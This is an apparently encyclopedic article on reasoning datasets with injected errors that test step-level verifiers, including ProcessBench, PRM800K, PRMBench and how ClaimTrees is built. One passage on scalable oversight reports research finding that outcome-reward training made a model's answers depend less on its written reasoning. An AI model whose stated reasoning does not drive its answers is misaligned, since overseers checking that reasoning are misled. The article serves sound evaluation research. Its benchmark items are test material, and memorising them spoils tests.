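# Synthetic reasoning datasets with injected errors for testing verifiers of multi-step reasoning

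## Reasoning steps, verifiers and kinds of error

Synthetic reasoning datasets with injected errors are collections of worked solutions to reasoning problems in which the makers have placed mistakes at known positions. Researchers use them to test verifiers, which are systems that judge the steps of a reasoning chain. A verifier can be a prompted language model, a specially trained model or an ordinary program. A reasoning chain, also called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace", is a sequence of written steps that leads from given information to a conclusion. Large language models routinely write such chains when they work on mathematics, logic or questions about a document.

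A small algebra problem illustrates what a verifier has to do. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, the denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. This is correct, since 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) used an example of this kind, and *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to show how errors propagate through a chain of reasoning.

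### Why the final answer is not enough

The easiest check on a chain compares its last line with a known answer, but it misses every mistake that leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model working on the fraction writes 5x = 6x + 14, with the wrong sign, and then concludes x = 14, although its own equation gives x = −14. The two errors cancel, so a grader who looks only at the answer gives full marks.

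Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to look for errors in solutions by 2024-era Qwen and LLaMA models. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found an error in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets that reach olympiad level. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, studied newer models that had to reason from a supplied text. Of the chains with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. This figure is not directly comparable with those in *ProcessBench*, because it is a percentage of flawed chains rather than of solutions with correct answers. It is also weak evidence of how often ordinary output goes wrong, because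 the chains were chosen for having divided automatic judges.

Pham and colleagues found the reverse mismatch, in chains whose every step had support in the text but whose answer was wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a methodological guide, concludes that claims about reasoning need evidence about the intermediate steps as well as the answer. One practical reason it gives is that when a software agent acts on its intermediate steps, one bad step can do damage even if the final answer is right.

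### Claims and soundness

You and colleagues describe a chain as a list of claims. The base claims are the statements that the problem supplies, such as facts or rules, and the verifier takes them as true. The fraction problem has two base claims, the relation between denominator and numerator and the value 2/5. Each step adds a derived claim. A claim can be defined as anything from a single equation to a whole proof, but a method that labels claims cannot locate an error within a long one.

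Formally, a reasoning chain is a sequence C₁, …, Cₙ, Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ of n base claims followed by m derived ones. You et al. call the chain "hard-sound" if each derived claim follows with certainty from all the claims before it. By induction, every derived claim in a hard-sound chain follows from the base claims. If a chain is not hard-sound, however, the definition does not separate its good steps from its bad ones, because a late step may follow validly from a false earlier claim.

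Labelling individual steps requires a stricter rule. A step is sound if it follows from the base claims and earlier sound steps; otherwise it is unsound. A checker can apply this rule mechanically. It starts with the base claims as premises, tests whether each step follows from the premises, and adds the step to them only if it does. The first error is the earliest unsound step in the chain.

On the blog DebugML, You and colleagues set the correct solution of the fraction problem beside a faulty one.

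| Line | Correct chain | Faulty chain | Fault in the faulty chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | Let the numerator be x | none |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | none |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | ungrounded |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | invalid |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = 5 | propagated |

Line 3 of the faulty chain is ungrounded because it has 3/5 where the problem has 2/5, which conflicts with a base claim. Line 4 is invalid because it miscalculates: cross-multiplying with 3/5 gives 5x = 9x − 21, not 5x = 9x − 20. Line 5 is a propagated error, a step that would follow from the steps before it but relies on an unsound one. It correctly derives 4x = 20 and x = 5 from 5x = 9x − 20, but a numerator of 5 makes the fraction 5/8, which is neither the problem's 2/5 nor the miscopied 3/5.

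Line 4 also relies on an unsound step, but it adds a mistake of its own. With correct algebra, it would have read 5x = 9x − 21, which would have been a propagated error, and the chain would have ended at x = 21/4. Steps after the first error can still be sound. For example, a sixth line repeating that the denominator is 3x − 7 would be sound because it does not depend on lines 3 to 5. Labeling the later steps therefore requires knowing which steps each one depends on, as well as where the first error occurs.

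### Whether x = 5 counts as right or wrong

A marker could reasonably call the last line of the faulty chain correct, because it follows from the line above, or incorrect, because it does not follow from the problem. Datasets use two labelling conventions for such cases. Under local validity, a step is correct if it follows from the lines just before it, even if those lines are wrong. Under soundness from the base claims, a step is correct only if its support traces back to the problem without relying on an error.

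School examiners use the local rule when they give credit for an "error carried forward", meaning correct work that follows from an earlier mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly reject this rule in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs. They count any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect, because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is correct. Pham and colleagues likewise accept a deduction only if it rests entirely on the supplied text.

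Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, come closer to labelling local validity. One of their examples states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. Their annotators mark this inference as logically correct even though the figure for Texas is false, and check facts in a separate task. But Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of a logical step undefined if it comes after a faulty inference. Under that rule, x = 5 would get no label because it comes after the miscalculation.

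Other researchers have tried to avoid this choice. Zheng and colleagues ask verifiers only for the earliest error, because valid algebra performed on a wrong value of x is hard to class as right or wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) labels a step an "accumulation error" if it is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which concerns reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error as a premise to advance the argument, but a step that merely restates the error can still count as correct.

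The conventions can also disagree in the opposite direction. In the chain with two cancelling sign slips, x = 14 does not follow from 5x = 6x + 14, so the step is wrong under local validity. But 14 does follow from the problem, so the step is correct if the only requirement is that the base claims support the statement, though a marker who expects to see how the 14 was derived would still object.

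Neither convention is wrong, because they serve different uses. Someone repairing the faulty chain wants to know that the method in line 5 needs no repair, while someone about to use the answer wants to know that x = 5 cannot be relied on. But scores from datasets labelled under different conventions are not directly comparable, since the same verdict on the same line can earn a point in one and lose it in the other. Lee and Hockenmaier also document inconsistent use of the term "faithfulness", which sometimes means consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, and sometimes an accurate account of the model's internal process.

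### Three families of verifier

The simplest verifier, often called an "LLM judge" or "critic", is a general language model prompted to judge the chain. It receives the problem and all the steps at once and returns either a label for each step or the number of the first wrong one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a format in which the model first writes out its checking, then gives the index of the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none. A judge can fail by accepting a bad chain, rejecting a good one, or detecting an error but placing it at the wrong step. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict. Its weakness is that it checks each step with the whole chain in view. When it checks x = 5, for example, it also has the line above, 5x = 9x − 20, and may accept x = 5 because the two lines agree.

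A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a reasoning chain. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a score for every step, and a threshold converts the score into a verdict. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels. Some PRMs are trained on judgements of whether each step is correct, and others on estimates of how often solutions that continue from a given step reach the right answer, which need no human labels for the steps. PRMs trained on these estimates can give a high score to a wrong step from which models usually recover, or a low score to a correct step that rarely leads to the right answer. Pandit and colleagues criticize PRMs in general for this, but by Lee and Hockenmaier's account the criticism applies only to those trained on such estimates.

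An entailment model estimates the probability that a set of statements, the premises, supports another statement, the hypothesis. In an example from You and colleagues, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset, and a model might give 0.85 to the hypothesis that she is going for an evening run. To verify a chain, one applies the model to each step in turn, and the result depends heavily on the choice of premises. With all earlier lines as premises, x = 5 passes, for the same reason that a prompted judge can accept it. Using only the base claims excludes the errors but also the sound intermediate results, so a correct step far down a long chain may look unsupported. Comparing a step with one earlier line at a time fails where the step needs several premises together. The method of You and colleagues keeps as premises only the claims that have already passed, except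 that it keeps each doubtful claim with a probability equal to its score. In the faulty chain it should discard lines 3 and 4, leaving only the problem and the first two lines, which do not support x = 5. The method still depends on an entailment model that can judge a single step well.

### What verifiers are used for

One use of verifiers is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several solutions to the same problem, a verifier scores the steps of each, and the user keeps the solution with the best score. Verifiers can also score unfinished solutions to steer a search towards the more promising continuations.

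Developers also use verifiers in training. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for its final answer, which would reinforce a chain of reasoning with two sign errors that cancel out as strongly as a correct one. A verifier can supply a reward for the steps. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Pham and colleagues report that adding a step-level signal improved both answer accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning, while Pandit and colleagues point to earlier work in which step rewards brought only limited gains over outcome rewards.

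The most ambitious use of verifiers is to help supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. This is called scalable oversight, and Zheng and colleagues place their benchmark within it. If the system writes down its reasoning, a verifier can look for the faulty step so that a person doesn't have to redo the work.

That only helps if the written reasoning is connected to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on a small Qwen model trained on 40 tasks with rewards for final answers. They cut chains short to see whether the model's answer changed, and they gave the chains to a second model, with and without the question, to see whether it reached the same answer both times. During training, the answer came to depend less on the chain in 19 tasks, and the chain became less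 sufficient without the question in 17. Training briefly on good chains beforehand, or adding rewards for the two properties, largely fixed this. Without such a measure, a supervisor can check that every step is sound and still not know whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

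## Why errors are placed by construction

Testing a verifier requires reasoning chains whose steps have trustworthy labels. Researchers usually collect chains from language models and have people label the steps. But labeling is slow, annotators often disagree, and in most projects they stop at the first error. Researchers who want labels for the rest of the chain have therefore started to insert the errors themselves.

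### What makes real chains hard to label

Labeling a step first requires deciding where it starts and ends. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into fragments too short to judge, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They had a Qwen model divide every solution again, then removed those whose final answer had changed.

Judging the steps is harder. Even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% of those for grade-school problems, but only 47.8% of those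 from Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets. Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than the full set of solutions would be, since solutions that experts disagree on are likely to be hard for verifiers too.

Newer models add a further difficulty because they write much longer chains and switch approaches partway through. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged 27% of the sections in such chains to be redundant. They also judged that about two thirds of the passages in which a model re-examined its own work were useless. If a model makes a mistake, abandons that approach and starts again, the later steps may not rely on the mistake, and an annotator has to trace which of them do.

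Some projects avoid that work with a blanket rule. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look only for the first significant error, and every later step counts as incorrect, even if it is sound and does not depend on the error. The more lenient rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) count a later step as good if it corrects the mistake.

### Four labelled datasets

PRM800K, released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the solutions, so the errors are natural. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of trial questions.

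For about 95% of PRM800K, labelling ended at the first negative step. In the remaining 5%, from an earlier phase, labellers compared several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. The dataset is therefore of almost no use for testing whether a verifier detects propagated errors. Lightman and colleagues built it to compare training on step labels with training on final answers, and stopping at the first error kept that comparison simple and the labelling cheap.

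The errors are natural, but the solutions were selected. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labelling those would improve the PRM most. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer.

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and LLaMA models. The problems come from four public test sets. The grade-school set accounts for 400 solutions, and the three harder sets account for 1,000 each. The errors are natural. Human experts labeled each solution with the position of its earliest error, or as having no error. They found errors in 2,221 solutions and none in the other 1,179. Steps after the first error have no label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this format to evaluate PRMs.

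DeltaBench contains 1,236 chains, which He and colleagues labelled all the way to the end. Of these, 562 are in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in the natural sciences and 147 in general reasoning. The chains come from three models that write long chains before answering (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The errors are natural, though He and colleagues used automatic checks to select chains that were likely to contain one.

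The chains average 4,418 tokens, or word fragments, so labelling every step would cost too much. Instead, GPT-4 grouped the steps into an average of 16 sections per chain, and graduates in the relevant subjects labelled each section. For flawed sections, they also recorded the step where the error begins, an explanation and a correction. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each chain, and five more people made spot checks. The labelling cost about $15 per chain.

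Sections after the first error thus have labels, but the meaning of those labels is less certain when a section only inherits an error. On DebugML, You and colleagues suggest that DeltaBench labels first errors reliably but does not consistently label propagated errors as unsound. They offer this as a likely explanation of verifiers' scores, which is weaker evidence than an audit of the labels.

To build PRMBench, Song, Su et al. (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and prompted GPT-4o to rewrite them with particular kinds of error. The dataset has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Eight of its nine categories contain errors, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The ninth consists of 165 correct solutions by QwQ, which test whether a verifier accepts different valid routes to the same answer. You et al. list PRMBench among benchmarks of natural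 reasoning chains. That description fits the original solutions, which a model wrote while solving the problems, but not the errors, which GPT-4o added on instruction.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found that over 92% of the modifications were correct and reasonable. If that rate holds for the rest, up to about 500 cases contain a modification that a person would reject. Labels are therefore not guaranteed to be exact when a language model injects the errors.

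Every step in PRMBench has a label, including those after the first fault. The average solution has 13.4 steps, with the first fault at about the eighth, but only 2.1 steps are labelled faulty. Of the five or six steps after the first fault, only about one is labelled wrong. GPT-4o may have left the later steps as they were in the correct solution, so that they do not build on the fault, or they may build on it and still be labelled correct. Either way, PRMBench has few labelled propagated errors.

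It also counts redundant and circular steps as faults, not just unsound ones, and about a quarter of the cases test for them. A redundant step can follow from the base claims, so a verifier that checks only soundness would accept it and lose a point.

### Where the problem and the error come from

A dataset can have synthetic problems, synthetic errors, or both. Two further datasets, ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, come from You and colleagues. ClaimTrees consists of chains over abstract rules, such as one that allows DG to be derived from AZ, and CaptainCookRecipes consists of chains of cooking steps adapted from recipes.

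| | Injected error | Natural error |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem made by rules** | ClaimTrees | some logic puzzles in DeltaBench |
| **Problem taken from the world** | PRMBench, CaptainCookRecipes | PRM800K, ProcessBench, most of DeltaBench |

CaptainCookRecipes is close to the border between the rows because it uses real-world recipes, but a program turns them into explicit rules before building the chains. Among these datasets, the top right cell contains only some of DeltaBench's general-reasoning problems, which He and colleagues drew partly from puzzle collections such as ZebraLogicBench.

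ClaimTrees and ProcessBench differ in both their problems and their errors. If a verifier does well on the abstract rules and badly on the olympiad solutions, the mathematics may be too hard for it, or it may be poor at spotting the kind of mistake that models make. Telling these apart requires data from the other two combinations, which are abstract-rule problems with model-made errors and olympiad solutions with injected errors.

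### The case for construction

The main advantage is that the labels follow from how the data are made. In ClaimTrees, the generator leaves one rule out of the problem but still uses it in the reasoning chain, which makes the step that uses the rule and all later steps unsound. Nobody has to judge these steps, including the ones that inherit the error.

You et al. built the two datasets because existing benchmarks often lacked long chains with clear error propagation. They also wanted to find the conditions under which their own method most outperforms others, and they chose conditions that they expected other verifiers to handle badly. This doesn't make the labels less exact, but it means the scores are not a neutral ranking of verifiers.

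Placing errors by construction still leaves a choice of labelling convention. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains PRMs on symbolic chains and labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. Taken literally, that rule labels a propagated error valid, whereas ClaimTrees labels it unsound. A program that records what each step relies on can produce both labels for the same chain, while human annotators would have to check the chain against both conventions.

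Placing errors by construction also makes large datasets cheaper. Labelling DeltaBench cost roughly $18,500, at $15 a chain, and that cost rises in proportion to the number of chains. A program can write more chains for almost nothing, including kinds that are rare in real data. Fewer than 200 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench have 15 steps or more, judging by the percentages that Zheng and colleagues give, so a comparison of early and late errors in solutions of that length would soon be down to a few dozen cases. ClaimTrees has chains of up to 50 steps, and its makers could have generated any number of them.

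Finally, a generator can use symbols that appear in no model's training data. All four labelled datasets draw on MATH (PRMBench does so through PRM800K). Lightman and colleagues point out that people discuss MATH problems online, often in rephrased form, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. They saw no clear signs of memorisation but could not rule it out. A verifier that had memorised the correct numerator, 14, could reject a chain that ends in x = 5 without checking any of the steps.

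The datasets can also contaminate one another. The training part of PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, and Zheng and colleagues took ProcessBench's MATH problems from the same test set. Training a PRM on PRM800K may therefore expose it to problems that appear in ProcessBench, though with different solutions.

The generator invents the rules for each problem, so a model cannot use its training data to determine whether DG follows from AZ in a particular problem. You et al. also shuffle the rules so that their order provides no clues. Once such a dataset is public, a model can still learn its general format, but generating new symbols and rules makes memorized answers useless.

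### Length, difficulty and the position of the error

Suppose a verifier does worse on chains of 15 steps than on chains of five. It may handle longer text less well, or the longer chains may come from harder problems, in which each step is harder to check. Because length and difficulty vary together, they are confounded, and the fall in scores alone cannot show which is responsible.

In real data, longer solutions tend to come from harder problems. Among the flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 3.4% of those for grade-school problems have at least ten steps, compared with 17.8% for MATH and 33.9% for OlympiadBench, one of its two olympiad-level sets. Of all the solutions with 15 or more steps, over four fifths come from the two olympiad-level sets. He et al. report that prompted judges do worse on the longer chains in DeltaBench, and attribute this to the difficulty of evaluating long outputs.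 If those chains also come from harder problems, problem difficulty could produce the same pattern.

It is hard to use ProcessBench to compare long and short solutions to problems of similar difficulty. Only about ten of the 400 solutions to its grade-school problems have ten steps or more. The olympiad-level sets have plenty of long solutions, but their problems still differ in difficulty, and a model may write more when a problem is hard for it. Zheng and colleagues also found that incorrect solutions usually have more steps than correct ones, so a verifier could raise its score by marking long solutions as incorrect more often.

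In ClaimTrees every step applies one rule to one symbol, so the steps in a chain of 50 are no harder than those in a chain of five. The longer chain needs more rules in the problem, though, which gives the verifier more text to search. To separate the effect of chain length from that of the added text, You and colleagues compared long chains with wide ones that had the same number of nodes. The wide ones start from several places at once and include material irrelevant to a given conclusion.

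The position of the error raises similar difficulties. In ProcessBench, a large share of the first errors fall within the first few steps, so few cases have a long stretch of sound reasoning before the mistake. A generator can put the error anywhere, but changing the length of a simple chain also changes the number of sound steps before the error or the number of steps that inherit it. If a ten-step chain has its first error at step 3, two sound steps come before it and seven propagated errors follow. In a twenty-step chain, keeping the error at step 3 gives seventeen propagated errors, while keeping seven propagated errors means moving the error to step 13, after twelve sound steps. An experimenter can construct both versions and test whether the verifier's score depends on the number of sound steps before the error or on the number of steps that inherit it.

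The drawback of this control is that the dataset's maker chooses the errors, so a verifier that catches every missing rule may still overlook the misunderstood questions and poor choices of strategy that He and colleagues found in real output. Problems built from explicit rules also leave out much of the background knowledge, loose wording and changes of plan that a verifier must handle in real reasoning chains.

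## Building a chain from abstract rules and removing one rule

ClaimTrees has the simplest construction of the datasets introduced so far. Every rule has one condition and one result, and the injected error is a step that uses a missing rule. This makes it easy to see why each step gets its label and where a carelessly written generator would mislabel one.

### Earlier rule worlds

Researchers were already generating small worlds of facts and rules to test whether language models could reason. For RuleTaker (2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson used a program to generate facts and if-then rules in simple English and work out which statements follow. Models answered true-or-false questions about each world. In ProofWriter (2021), by Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, models must also give the proof. Saparov and He built PrOntoQA (2023) mainly around invented categories, such as "wumpus", so that general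 knowledge would not help.

Researchers now use such datasets to test verifiers too. *VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2026) uses ProofWriter to test a method that translates the steps of a chain into formal logic so that an automated solver can check them.

You et al. cite none of the three generators, but ClaimTrees also relies on a program that holds all the rules and can therefore compute what follows from them. ClaimTrees is simpler, with no English categories and no rules with several conditions. The older generators mainly produce problems for a model to solve, while ClaimTrees supplies finished chains in which some steps are deliberately invalid.

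### The construction in order

The authors' blog, DebugML, has an example that starts from the symbol D8. A generator can build it in seven stages:

1. Draw symbols that have no meaning and are all different. The example has ten: D8, U8, DG, G8, VD, H3, AZ, SG, C6 and GM.
2. Link them into a path, D8 → U8 → DG → G8 → VD → H3 → AZ → SG → C6 → GM, which has nine links.
3. Write each link as a rule and the first symbol as a fact. The rule D8 → U8 means that anyone who has D8 can derive U8, and the fact reads "I have D8".
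4. Write one step of the chain for each rule. Step 1 begins with "I have D8", cites the rule D8 → U8 and ends with "now I have U8".
5. Delete one rule from the problem, here AZ → SG, and leave the chain as it is.
6. Shuffle the remaining rules.
7. Label the steps. The step that uses the deleted rule is unsound, and so are all later ones. The steps before it are sound.

The chain is a filled-in template, so it needs no language model to write it.

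You et al. report results for chains of length 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. They state in the paper that each experiment used a subset of the examples, but not how many chains of each length they tested or how they chose which rule to delete.

The published scores suggest that, on average, the error falls near the middle of the chain. One of the verifiers gave every step the same label, so its scores depend only on the mix of labels in the data. Working backwards from those scores shows that between 49% and 52% of the steps are unsound at each chain length. A generator that deleted any rule except the first with equal probability would produce this share, but so would other methods. In individual chains the error can come later, as it does at step 7 of 9 in the D8 example and at the last of four steps in a shorter example in the paper.

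### The D8 example

DebugML prints steps 5 to 8 of the chain, and the rules determine the rest. The problem contains the fact D8 and the eight rules that remain after the deletion.

| Step | Rule that the step uses | Rule in the problem? | Can the rules reach the starting symbol? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D8 → U8 | yes | yes | sound |
| 2 | U8 → DG | yes | yes | sound |
| 3 | DG → G8 | yes | yes | sound |
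| 4 | G8 → VD | yes | yes | sound |
| 5 | VD → H3 | yes | yes | sound |
| 6 | H3 → AZ | yes | yes | sound |
| 7 | AZ → SG | **no** | yes | unsound, first error |
| 8 | SG → C6 | yes | **no** | unsound, propagated error |
| 9 | C6 → GM | yes | **no** | unsound, propagated error |

Step 7 fails for a different reason from steps 8 and 9. A verifier can catch step 7 by checking the problem for the rule AZ → SG, which is missing. The rules for steps 8 and 9 are in the problem, so a verifier that only looks up rules will accept both. To reject step 8, it has to track that the chain never validly derived SG, even though step 7 ends with "now I have SG" and step 8 begins with "I have SG".

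The problem does not support step 7, but it does not contradict it either, since it contains no statement that AZ cannot lead to SG. You and colleagues distinguish claims that do not follow from claims that are provably false. In their example of the runner Sarah, her shoes and her stretching do not imply that she lives in Philadelphia, but nothing shows that claim to be false. A verifier that only looks for contradictions between a step and the problem would therefore find no error in step 7.

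Among older generators, RuleTaker treats any statement that cannot be derived from the rules as false, so SG would be false in this example. ProofWriter also has a version that treats such a statement as unknown. The choice does not affect the labels in ClaimTrees, because step 7 lacks support either way.

### The label rule in terms of a graph

The deletion marks the first error, but labelling by position alone works only for a simple path. A more general method treats the problem as a directed graph, with symbols as nodes and rules as arrows. Let F be the set of symbols given as facts and R the set of rules left in the problem. Reach(F, R) is the set of symbols reachable from F by following rules in R.

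A step that uses the rule a → b is sound if it meets two conditions:

- a → b is in R;
- a is in Reach(F, R).

If either condition fails, the step is unsound. These are the two middle columns of the table.

A program can compute the reachable set by search. It starts with the facts, adds the result of every rule whose condition is already in the set, and stops when no rule adds anything new. In the D8 example, it starts with D8, then adds U8, DG, G8, VD, H3 and AZ in turn. No remaining rule starts from AZ, so the search stops with seven symbols in the set, leaving out SG, C6 and GM.

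This agrees with the earlier definition, under which a step may also rely on earlier sound steps. The first sound step applies a rule in the problem to a reachable symbol, so its result is also reachable. The same argument applies to every later sound step, so sound steps only derive symbols that are already in Reach(F, R).

The rule would count the step H3 → AZ as sound even if the chain had not first derived H3, because the problem supports H3. This case does not arise in ClaimTrees because each chain visits the symbols in order.

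The paper's shorter example contains an easy counting mistake. Its chain runs from AZ through DG, SG and H3 to VD, and the problem lacks the rule H3 → VD. You et al. write that the steps are unsound from the third onward, but the third step uses SG → H3, which is in the problem. The chain first uses the missing rule in the fourth step, so only that step is unsound by the reachability rule.

### How a second route makes the labels wrong

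Suppose the problem in the D8 example also contained the rule U8 → SG. The rules could then reach SG without the deleted rule, because D8 gives U8 and U8 gives SG. Step 7 would still be unsound because it cites the deleted rule, AZ → SG. Steps 8 and 9 would now be sound because the problem contains the rules they use, and its rules can reach both SG and C6.

A generator that marks every step after the deletion as unsound would mislabel steps 8 and 9. A verifier that found the second route and correctly accepted both steps would then be scored as wrong on both. The second route can also consist of two rules, such as U8 → K4 and K4 → SG, which are harder to notice than a single rule when they are far apart in a long shuffled list.

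A plain path has no second route as long as all its symbols differ. If the generator drew U8 again in place of C6, the last step would use U8 → GM. That step would be sound even though it comes after the error, because U8 has been reachable since step 1. Such repeats are likely in long chains unless the generator rules them out. If each symbol is a letter followed by a letter or digit, there are 936 possible symbols, and fifty independent draws have about a 74% chance of at least one repeat. A repeat can make a later step sound in this way only if one occurrence comes before the deletion and one after it.

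The danger is greater in problems with several branches. You et al. also built trees in which paths from several starting symbols lead to one final symbol. If the problem gives only one starting symbol as a fact, the other branches cannot be used to get around the missing rule. If it gives all of them, the final symbol can still be reached through another branch. Where branches join before the final symbol, steps after the junction can become sound again.

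The generator can guard against this by running the search after the deletion. In the D8 example, it should check whether SG, C6 or GM is reachable, because a rule such as U8 → C6 would leave step 8 unsound but make step 9 sound. If any of the three is reachable, the generator can either recompute the labels or discard the problem and draw another.

Recomputing corrects steps 8 and 9, but whether step 7 is correct remains debatable. Step 7 contains two claims, that a certain rule leads to SG and that SG is now available. If there is a second route to SG, then SG is available even though the rule is missing. A verifier could reasonably accept the step if it judges only the conclusion, but should reject it if it judges the derivation. Discarding the problem avoids this dispute and is usually the better choice, since new problems are very easy to generate.

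### Moving the error without changing the chain

The generator deletes a rule from the problem and leaves the chain unchanged, so it can move the error without rewriting any step. The D8 chain has nine rules and yields nine problems, each missing a different rule. Removing D8 → U8 makes all nine steps unsound, while removing C6 → GM affects only the last step.

These problems let an experimenter compare a verifier's verdicts on identical text. Step 8 is sound if only the last rule is missing and unsound if AZ → SG is missing. A verifier that gives step 8 the same verdict in both cases is not taking into account which rule is missing.

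A tenth version, with all nine rules, would test whether the verifier flags an error in a chain that has none. According to the published description, the plain chains in ClaimTrees always lack one rule, so they do not include this case.

Without such chains, a step's position partly predicts whether it is sound. In every plain chain the last step is unsound, and early steps are more often sound than late ones. If each of the nine rules is equally likely to be missing, someone who marked steps 1 to 4 sound and steps 5 to 9 unsound, without reading any of them, would be right about 75% of the time. Nothing would lead a prompted model that has never seen the dataset to guess this way, but a verifier trained on similar chains could learn to.

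### Separating chain length from the number of rules

A nine-step chain comes with eight rules and one fact, and a 49-step chain with 48 rules and one fact, so the longer problem has both a longer chain and a longer list of base claims. Adding forty rules about unrelated symbols to the nine-step problem would separate the effects of the two, because both problems would then have 49 base claims. A drop in scores from the original short problem to the padded one would suggest that the verifier has trouble searching the list. A further drop from the padded problem to the long one would come from the length of the chain, provided the experimenter also keeps the share of unsound steps the same.

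### Symbol names and rule order

You et al. chose abstract symbols such as AZ and SG, which have no common-sense connection, to keep knowledge of the world out of the test. With real statements, a verifier might supply the missing rule itself. If a problem lacked the rule that rain makes the street wet, many readers would still accept the step from rain to a wet street, and labelling that step "unsound" would penalise them for common sense.

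A verifier also can't infer the links in one problem from those in another. For example, DG leads to SG in the paper's shorter example and to G8 in the D8 example. To check whether names influence a verifier, an experimenter can rename every symbol consistently throughout a problem and its chain. Renaming doesn't change the correct labels, so a verifier whose verdicts change is reacting to the names.

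Shuffling the rules removes a different clue. In path order, each rule begins with the symbol that ended the previous one, so the missing rule would leave a visible break, with H3 → AZ directly before SG → C6. A verifier could find the first error from the list without reading the chain. You et al. also mention greedy reasoning, which here would mean taking whichever rule comes next instead of searching the whole list.

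A single shuffle can leave parts of the original order intact by chance. In the D8 problem as DebugML prints it, H3 → AZ still comes directly before SG → C6, and three other rules, from D8 to G8, still follow one another in path order. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires several shuffles of the same problem, preferably with the ordered version for comparison.

### Extra branches

In the wide version of ClaimTrees, three or five starting symbols lead to the same final symbol along branches three or five levels deep. The chain follows one branch, and the rules on the other branches are irrelevant to the chain.

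In the wide problems, the missing rule can be on the branch that the chain follows or on another branch. If it is on another branch, every step in the chain is sound, so the wide problems include error-free chains, which the plain problems lack.

This also changes the mix of labels. The same calculation, based on the verifier that gave every step one label, suggests that roughly 20% to 23% of steps are unsound with three starting symbols and 11% with five, compared with about half in the plain chains. These shares are close to what we would expect if the missing rule were equally likely to be on any branch. With five branches, about four in five chains would then contain no error.

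Long and wide problems thus differ in both their shape and their proportion of unsound steps. A verifier that tends to accept steps will make fewer mistakes on the wide problems because a larger share of their steps is sound. Keeping the missing rule on the chain's own branch and varying only the number of other branches would isolate the effect of the branches.

### False steps that lead nowhere

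In a plain chain, every step after the first error is unsound. A verifier could therefore get a perfect score by finding the first error and rejecting every step after it, without checking what those steps depend on. On chains where some later steps don't depend on the error, it would reject sound steps.

To make another variant that exposes this, You and colleagues inserted steps that use a non-existent rule and whose results no later step uses. In the D8 chain, such a step could come after step 4, when VD is available. It would cite a rule VD → K4, which the problem does not contain, and conclude K4. This step is unsound, but the next one remains sound because it starts from VD, not K4.

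The published versions have one, two or five inserted steps. You et al. describe each version as having five valid claims, but the single-label verifier's scores are consistent only with four sound steps. They are probably counting symbols, since a path through five symbols has four steps. The lengths given for the plain chains may also count symbols, in which case the D8 example, with ten symbols and nine steps, would have length 10.

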